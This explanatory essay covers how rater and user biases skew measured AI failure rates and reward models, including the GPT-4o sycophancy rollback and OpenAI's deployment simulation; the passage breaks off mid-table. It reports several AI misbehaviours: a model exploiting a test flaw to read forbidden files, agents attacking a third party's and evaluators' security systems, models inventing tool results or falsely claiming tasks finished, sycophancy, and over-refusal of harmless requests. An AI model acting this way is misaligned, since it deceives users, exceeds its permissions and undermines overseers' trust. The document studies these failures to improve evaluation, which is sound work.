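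An incident in Anthropic's report shows how useful a single case can be. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. The partner searched its older records, found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing, and fixed the flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and did not treat it as evidence of significant misalignment. It acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught this and other recent incidents, and added measures of such behaviour to its automated audit.

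## How human raters notice, remember and score failures

Developers also learn about failures from people who aren't trying to cause them, including paid raters and users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response. Salience can skew this feedback by influencing which conversations users rate, which flaws raters notice, and how a rater's attention and standards change over a session. People usually rate a response while it is still in front of them, so much of the distortion doesn't depend on memory.

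### Which conversations users rate

Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of conversations, and users rate 5% of the failures and 0.5% of the successes. Of 10,000 conversations, 200 fail and 9,800 succeed. Users rate 10 of the failures and 49 of the successes, so failures make up 17% of the 59 rated conversations. A developer who took those 59 as a fair sample would think the assistant failed more than eight times as often as it does.

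Statisticians call the chance that a given use enters a sample its inclusion probability. Here a failure is ten times as likely as a success to be sampled, so the odds of failure in the sample are ten times the odds across all uses. Being ten times as likely to recall a failure as a success would have the same effect.

Measured response rates are low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed a feedback button on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations. An overall rate like this can't show whether users rate failures more often than successes. Users in the example above also rate about 0.6% of conversations, but the overall rate could be the same if they rated failures and successes equally often, and then failures would make up only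 2% of the ratings. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to judge a random sample of the unrated responses.

Users' written feedback is more clearly skewed toward the negative. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify developers' follow-up messages, and it labelled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive. That doesn't mean the assistant failed seven times as often as it succeeded, because a developer has to write again to get a broken answer fixed but can go back to work after a good one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback.

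Long conversations are also overrepresented among those with feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in the wording of 454 out of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from a public collection. Conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with two for the whole collection. Part of that gap arises because users can't react until the model has answered at least once. But Nam and colleagues found that negative conversations ran to about 10 turns, positive ones to about six and neutral ones to about four. A team that reads only the conversations with feedback will therefore see conversations that are longer and more troubled than usual.

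Few responses get a rating, but many users have rated at least one. In a survey reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 of 526 users had used the rating buttons, though people who answer surveys may also be more likely to use them.

Selection matters much less when nearly everyone responds. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 users submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5%. If users rated 86.5% of conversations and 2% of all conversations were failures, failures could make up at most 2.3% of the ratings, even if users rated every failure. The share could also be as low as zero, because all the failures could be among the unrated conversations.

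Nam and colleagues point out that feedback reflects only what users perceive, so some users may give a thumbs-up to a subtly wrong answer. Voluntary feedback may therefore exaggerate how common conspicuous failures are and miss wrong answers that seem plausible.

### Which flaws raters see in a response

Paid raters score whatever responses the developer assigns, so they don't choose the conversations. But they still have to find the flaws, and some flaws are much easier to find than others.

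Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* how much tone can affect whether raters notice factual errors. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. They then asked crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) to mark responses that contained factual errors, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

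| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive responses had the most errors and cautious responses the fewest, but the errors the crowdworkers found put the three tones in the reverse order. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

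The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers used only about 60 responses per style and knew what they were testing. Neither problem could easily explain a gap as large as 2.2% to 24.6%.

In another experiment in the same paper, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and a different group gave each response an overall score by their own standards. Refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors much less. Raters may legitimately dislike refusals more, since a refusal leaves the user with nothing. Refusals were also easier to see, and raters can't penalise an error they haven't seen. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

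One obvious flaw can also affect how raters judge the rest of a response. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed. Hosking and colleagues also had some crowdworkers check for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Nearly every error on the list was more strongly related to their scores than to the scores of crowdworkers who didn't use the list. The list may have brought those errors to mind, which would resemble availability, or it may have helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

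*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that people tend to choose the longer of two responses, and that they also reward responses that agree with the user. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Choosing the longer response is a mistake only if the extra text adds nothing useful, and the preference alone doesn't show whether it does.

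The most precise recent figures on length come from studies of AI judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices in 419 cases, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose a long answer over a concise one that people had preferred. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore strengthen the preference for length. Recent figures on how human raters respond to assertive wording are much harder to find, so the 2023 experiment remains the main evidence on that point.

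In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people caught faults in AI-written code more readily when the faults made automatic checks fail. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants readily found faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

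Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8). The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but some of it may have gone to fixing it. Preference raters who judge code face much the same problem, although these participants were reviewing code rather than comparing responses for training.

Raters may also see a flaw and not record it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it, and bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The failure rate that raters report therefore depends partly on their attitude to AI and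 on how much work it takes to flag an error.

### Rare failures and shifting standards

As AI systems improve, raters see fewer failures, and psychologists have found that rarity itself can change people's judgements. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in baggage screening and medical images.

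Much of the effect comes from people becoming less willing to answer "yes". When "no" is nearly always the right answer, searchers start to demand stronger evidence before saying "yes", so they make fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. They also saw neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and judged innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. The category kept widening even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist.

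Feedback seems to determine which way people shift. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. As blast cells grew rarer, people became more reluctant to report one when they were told after each image whether they had been right. Without feedback, they shifted little or not at all, and their idea of what counts as a blast cell did not clearly widen either. Lyu and colleagues note that this widening is less consistent across studies than the tendency to miss rare targets. It occurs most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear standard to apply.

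This suggests that whether AI raters miss failures or flag too many depends on the task. Raters who check sums against an answer key and know that errors are rare are more likely to miss some. Those who judge whether replies are "harmful" and never learn whether they were right are more likely to start flagging borderline replies.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are failures, a true rate of 1%. Raters who miss 30% of them and make no other mistakes report a rate of 0.7%. Raters who catch every failure but also flag 1% of the acceptable responses report 199 failures, or about 2%. If raters apply a broader definition of failure as a system improves, they will understate the improvement. A developer may also raise its standards deliberately. In both cases, scores from before and after the change are not comparable, but a change that nobody noticed is harder to correct.

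Researchers do not appear to have tested either effect directly on ratings of AI outputs. The closest evidence on rare targets comes from medical images that people labelled for training AI. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for blast cells and knew in advance how common they were. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average.

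Taking a majority vote made the problem worse. If each person spots a blast with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three will spot it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority is right less often than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 48.9%, it is right about 48.4% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Averaging helps when people are usually right, but here most of them were biased in the same direction. In a further experiment by Epping and colleagues on a commercial labelling platform, raters missed fewer of the rare cells, called blasts, when blasts made up half of the images on which they got feedback.

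The evidence for category widening is thinner. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people looked for straw-man arguments among 151 items from research on language technology, and one found seven while another found 42. The paper raises category widening as a possible bias in its labels and suggests testing for it by varying how many examples people see before they start labeling.

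### Attention and strain over a session

Raters may also miss rare failures because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly for this reason. If the same is true of rating, a long run of good responses could make a rater less likely to notice the next bad one.

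Seeing a failure may restore attention for a while. In the coding experiment, participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This pattern could easily be a fluke. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the overall detection rate was roughly 40% whether the silent defect came before or after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, the recent failure made participants more accurate. Availability would be a problem if a recent failure also led raters to see defects that weren't there, which this comparison did not measure.

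A rater's emotional state might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way of auditing preference data for this. They suspect that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, increasingly prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and validation. In their simplest model, the share of raters who prefer one response to another is

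p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the share without any stress effect, f is the fraction of ratings that people make under stress, and δ is how much stress changes the preference. If raters are otherwise evenly split, 20% of ratings come from stressed people, and stress adds 15 percentage points to the preference for the warmer response, 53% of all ratings will favour it.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove the extra three points. If raters who share an employer and a workload also make similar judgements, their ratings provide less information than the same number of independent ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the reduction with the survey correction that Kaur applied to similar test prompts. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the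 three-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

The paper reports no human ratings and no simulation, and its numbers are illustrative. The planned pilot study would examine responses from three versions of an open AI model, not the behaviour of raters. The evidence that data workers suffer strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence on preference raters is limited.

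If the hypothesis is right, raters should prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing material, but checking this requires records that AI companies keep private. Researchers would also have to rule out a change in the mix of tasks as the cause. Even a confirmed effect would not show that stressed raters misjudge how common failures are, because stress could change which responses raters prefer without changing which failures come to mind.

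### Inconsistent ratings

Raters often give inconsistent answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in preference data do not reflect stable preferences. In one of the two public datasets they reanalysed, a person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In that exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

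The other dataset contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, again on a scale up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

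The less consistent half of the raters also judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

That figure shows how fragile a majority label can be, but it doesn't measure the error in any system's failure rate, because the raters judged users' requests rather than AI replies. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. Part of the link between consistency and severity may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better training data.

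A person may give the same response two different ratings because they were guessing, misread it the first time, or had no real opinion, so inconsistency is not evidence of availability bias. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of the repeated-rating cases they classified to raters having no real preference, and about a third to raters forming an opinion on the spot from whatever considerations seemed relevant. Availability could influence which considerations those were, but the analysis did not test that.

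A rater with a strong availability bias could be perfectly consistent. Someone who once saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose might remember it whenever a medical question appears and score every medical answer too harshly. Consistency tests would not detect this bias, and removing inconsistent raters would give the biased ratings more weight.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of availability on preference data. Hosking and colleagues changed which errors raters had in mind by giving them a checklist, but did not vary which past failures raters remembered. A direct test would show one group of raters vivid failures and another group the same number of dull ones, then have both groups score the same new responses a few days later. The first group would be showing the bias if they wrongly marked more good responses as failures of the kind they had seen and were no better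 at catching real ones.

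## How skewed ratings change the trained model

When raters judge a flaw too harshly, their ratings can change how later models answer all users. Researchers do not appear to have traced availability bias as far as a trained model, but the mathematics of training predicts the effect it would have, and they have tested parts of that prediction on other biases.

### From a rater's choice to a score

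Preference training usually has three stages, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for changing it too much.

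Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The modeled probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A rater who is equally harsh on every response does little damage, because the difference stays the same. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models performed almost as well with a systematic shift in the training ratings as without one.

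Training runs the formula in reverse. Suppose a share p of raters choose A. The best-fitting difference in scores, d, is the one that makes those choices most probable, which means maximising

p × log P + (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

where P is the formula's prediction for d. The maximum comes where P equals p, so

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The reward model therefore learns the log-odds of the raters' choices, whatever the reasons behind them.

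Now suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but has a conspicuous flaw that raters overweight by 1.0. They choose as if A were worse by 0.5, and pick A 38% of the time instead of 62%. The reward model learns a difference of log(0.38/0.62), or about −0.5, so it ranks the worse response first even though it fits its data perfectly. The same reversal happens whenever the flawed response's true lead is less than 1.0.

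The 38% figure is not evidence that the extra penalty is a mistake. If the flaw is a dangerous drug dose, a heavy penalty may be right, in which case removing it would make the model worse. Attempts to remove the preference for long answers have run into this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two such methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

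### Why more ratings do not remove a shared bias

Random mistakes are less harmful than shared overweighting. If raters accidentally reverse 20% of their choices, a response that deserves 62% of the votes gets 57%. Its learned lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, but it stays ahead. With 100 ratings, the standard error is about five percentage points, so chance could easily hide that lead. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error is half a point. When raters share the overweighting, adding more of them also makes the response's share of the votes steadier, but it settles at 38%.

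Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of random rating mistakes. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. When random noise changed 33.6% of those choices, the benefit of extra data still followed roughly the same curve, although they suspect it takes more data to see the pattern clearly when the choices are noisy. The benefit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the curve is very flat. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%.

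Random noise in the labels does some damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in part of a public dataset. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the two responses' scores. Accuracy on the usual test barely changed, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong. Scores also depended more on response length as the noise increased.

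When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, the reward models kept most of what they had learned, but they lost nearly all of it when the swapped pairs were the closest 30%. A bias that raters share resembles the second case, because overweighting a flaw changes the majority's choice only when the two responses are fairly close. Wu's swaps were artificial, so they don't show how many real labels such a bias would reverse.

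Standard corrections for noise can make a shared bias worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that assumes raters reverse each choice at random with a known probability ε. For a single pair, it amounts to replacing the observed share of votes with

(observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 20%, the formula correctly turns 57% back into 62%. But if a shared bias produced the 38%, the formula turns it into 30%, which is further from the true value.

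### How optimisation enlarges a bias

The last stage of training can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of that stage:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(s × r)

Here r is the response's score and s is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the model originally writes only A and B, equally often. A's true lead is 0.5, and its learned lead is −0.5.

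| Strength of optimisation, s | How often the model writes A, with true scores | How often the model writes A, with learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

A model trained on skewed ratings would avoid conspicuous flaws even when that made its answers worse. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered raters' scores far more than factual errors did, so a model trained on such scores might learn to guess when it should decline.

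Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimising for a reward model's scores amplifies sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

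Their analysis also suggests how a rare flaw that nearly every rater notices and dislikes could have a large influence, whether or not that influence is deserved. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gap in scores between two kinds of response depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, and lopsided votes have extreme log-odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% reject it in the tenth. The first nine pairs contribute 0.41 each, or about 3.6 in total, and the tenth contributes −4.6. The reward model will therefore favour correction on average, even though agreement won nine of the ten pairs.

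Some evidence suggests that training amplifies a preference for length too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 finding that preference training greatly increased a slight preference for longer responses in the data. Developers can't rely on the reward model's scores to reveal such problems. When Wu trained a reward model on data with half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring of as many as 64 responses brought no real improvement, yet the top scores kept rising.

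### Skewed prompts and needless refusals

Training can also go wrong when every label is correct but the prompts are unlike those in real use. Suppose 95% of the training prompts containing the word "kill" are requests for help with violence, while most users who type the word want to stop a frozen program. A model that learns to refuse when it sees "kill" will do well in training but refuse those users' harmless requests.

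*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding some safety examples made models less harmful without hurting their general abilities, but adding too many led them to refuse safe questions. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues repeated the approach on three newer models, adding 1,000 harmful prompts with safe refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples. The two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. Both kinds of refusal increased together during training, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the models treating the two kinds of prompt as very similar.

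Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied which parts of a harmful request a model learns to refuse. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers removed the harmful content from their training requests and gave the remaining text to a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been undone. The model refused fewer than 4% of these harmless requests before the new safety training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. It still refused 71% when ordinary requests carried 80% of the weight in training.

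They then tried replacing about 22,000 general-purpose examples with just 248 harmless ones that closely matched the harmful requests.

| Training of the Llama 3 model | School maths problems refused | Harmless requests refused (Koala test set) | Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safety training | 0% | 5% | 86% |
| Harmful requests and general examples | 96% | 57% | 1% |
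| Harmful requests and matched examples | 1% | 21% | 8% |

The matched examples prevented most of the needless refusals but also led the model to answer a few more harmful requests. These rates come from a small, specially prepared model, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so commercial chatbots may behave quite differently. The results in the table, like those of Lu and colleagues, also come from models trained to imitate written answers rather than through preference training.

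The wording of refusals in the training data also affects the trained model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested training sets with between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. It found at every size that models refused fewer harmless requests when the examples only explained the problem and did not state a refusal.

Salience could contribute to this skew if a developer responds to a publicised failure by collecting hundreds of similar harmful prompts and no harmless ones that resemble them. Researchers don't appear to have measured how often that happens. It is often sensible to include more harmful prompts than users send, because some harmful answers do serious damage, but it is a mistake to leave out similar requests that the model should answer.

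### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

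OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

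OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were a better guide than the measurements, because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

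OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when user tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some users.

The case is stronger evidence that feedback misses hard-to-notice failures than that it exaggerates memorable ones. A user who enjoys being told they are right has little reason to press thumbs-down, so the reward signal does not penalize the flaw. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

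### Giving less weight to biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed in May 2026 that reward models should trust some choices less than others. Their method uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra number, β, for how rational the rater is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

When β is high, raters nearly always choose the response with the higher score, and when it is zero, they choose at random. Developers normally use one β for all choices. Using a single β doesn't correct bias, because halving it doubles the learned gaps in scores without changing the ranking.

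Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then calculate β separately for each choice:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses influence, and k sets how sharply the influence falls. In the main test, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002, so the method almost entirely discards suspicious choices.

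Horter and colleagues ran their tests on questions that each had one correct answer and one that reflected a known bias. The raters were simulated, and in the main test they favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Horter and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a small open language model, Mistral 7B, and counted how often that model chose correctly on 2,900 new questions.

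| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with fixed β | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model chose correctly 42.4% of the time. The adjusted method therefore improved the model even when most labels were wrong, while ordinary training taught it to choose the biased answer almost every time. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly. On a smaller test of 21 questions, the adjusted method got 49% right, against about 10% for ordinary training, but guessing between the two answers would have done as well.

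The method works only if the language model can detect the bias. Across the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, they rose by at most one point. The method also has to account for the rater's actual choice. When Horter and colleagues judged only whether a question invited bias, the benefit disappeared, probably because this no longer separated raters who avoided the bias from those who showed it.

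Real preference data is harder, because both responses often have merits. In the earlier example, 38% of raters choose A, and A's true lead is 0.5. Recovering that lead would require a β of about 0.4 for choices of B. If the language model gave every choice of B a D of 0.6, the reward model would put A ahead by about 6, and optimisation would then enlarge the new error. The test questions could not reveal this problem, since each had a single right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

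Availability was one of the biases in the main test, but the results provide little evidence about availability in ratings of AI. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote the questions for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) to test language models on managers' decisions, such as how to spend a budget. The smaller test covered eight other biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy.

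Availability bias may also be unusually hard to detect from a single choice. A rater who rejects a medical answer because they vividly remember another chatbot's mistake makes the same choice as one who has found a real error, and the language model has no information about what either rater remembers. The method cannot help with a flaw that every rater misses, because there are no better choices to weight more heavily.

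## Which failures get tested, and what replaying real conversations finds

Developers choose which failures to test for before they release a model, and that choice affects which ones they fix. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because none of its required tests measured sycophancy. Memorable failures are more likely to be tested, since somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. Developers can rely less on memory by replaying ordinary conversations through the new model and counting the failures.

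### How past failures become tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its models were already close to perfect on the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content. That test could no longer show whether a new model was better, so OpenAI built a harder one from real conversations. According to its safety report on GPT-5.5, the company chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI's October report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still includes a section on difficult prompts and another on conversations that users had flagged.

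Companies also write tests in response to attacks and accidents. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company checks new models against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. It added another test after the "Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and checked whether a model would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the 56% does not describe normal use.

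It makes sense to check that an accident won't happen again. But a test set that grows this way contains mainly failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it is likely to leave out wrong answers that users accept as correct.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI figures on 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT conversations. Nine of these, all types of forbidden content, had a matching test set of difficult prompts. In production, AI graders flagged GPT-5.4 for those nine about 274 times, and for the other 11 about 1,170 times, per 100,000 responses.

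The most common failure was presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated that it wasn't (322 per 100,000). The next most common were claiming to have finished an unfinished task (259), presenting uncertain information as certain (247) and misstating or inventing the results of tools (207). A response can count under several headings, so these figures are counts of flags, not of faulty responses. The difficult prompts covered only about a fifth of the flagged failures, though OpenAI also tests honesty in other ways, and some forbidden content does far more harm than a false claim to have finished a task.

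Even for the failures they cover, difficult prompts are a poor guide to which ones are common.

| Failure | Share of difficult prompts that GPT-5.4 failed | Flags in production per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 |

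On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in production, sexual content was eight times as common as violence. OpenAI had warned in its report on GPT-5.4 that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The prompts are useful for checking whether a known weakness has improved.

### A vivid failure and a dull one

Suppose a team has time to work on only one of two failures. The vivid one does 100 units of harm each time it happens, and the dull one does one unit. The team remembers several cases of the vivid failure and hardly any of the dull one, so it overestimates how often the first happens and underestimates how often the second does.

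| | Vivid failure | Dull failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per failure | 100 | 1 |
| Believed frequency | 1% | 0.1% |
| Actual frequency | 0.01% | 2% |
| Believed harm per 10,000 uses | 10,000 | 10 |
| Actual harm per 10,000 uses | 100 | 200 |

The team believes the vivid failure does 1,000 times as much total harm as the dull one, when it actually does half as much. The team has overestimated the vivid failure's frequency by a factor of 100 and underestimated the dull failure's frequency by a factor of 20, so its comparison of the two is off by a factor of 2,000.

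If the vivid failure did 1,000 units of harm each time instead of 100, it would do 1,000 units per 10,000 uses and deserve to come first. At 200 units each time, the two failures would do equal total harm. A rare failure can therefore deserve priority if it is severe enough. But the team could still divide its time badly, because at 1,000 units it would think the vivid failure was 10,000 times as harmful as the dull one, when it would actually be five times as harmful.

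Writing more prompts that provoke the vivid failure wouldn't correct those beliefs, because the prompts can't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has a way of estimating how often a new model will fail before anyone outside the company uses it. In June 2026 it described the method, called deployment simulation, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It has five steps:

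1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Have AI graders check the replies for known failures, and run an automated audit to look for new kinds.
4. Use the share of replies flagged for each failure as the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

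Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 failures they tracked, 11 involved unsafe content, such as help with self-harm or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as telling users that the model was working in the background when it wasn't. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

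Across the launches, OpenAI found that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that much would be 15 or 6.7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. The rates below are per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
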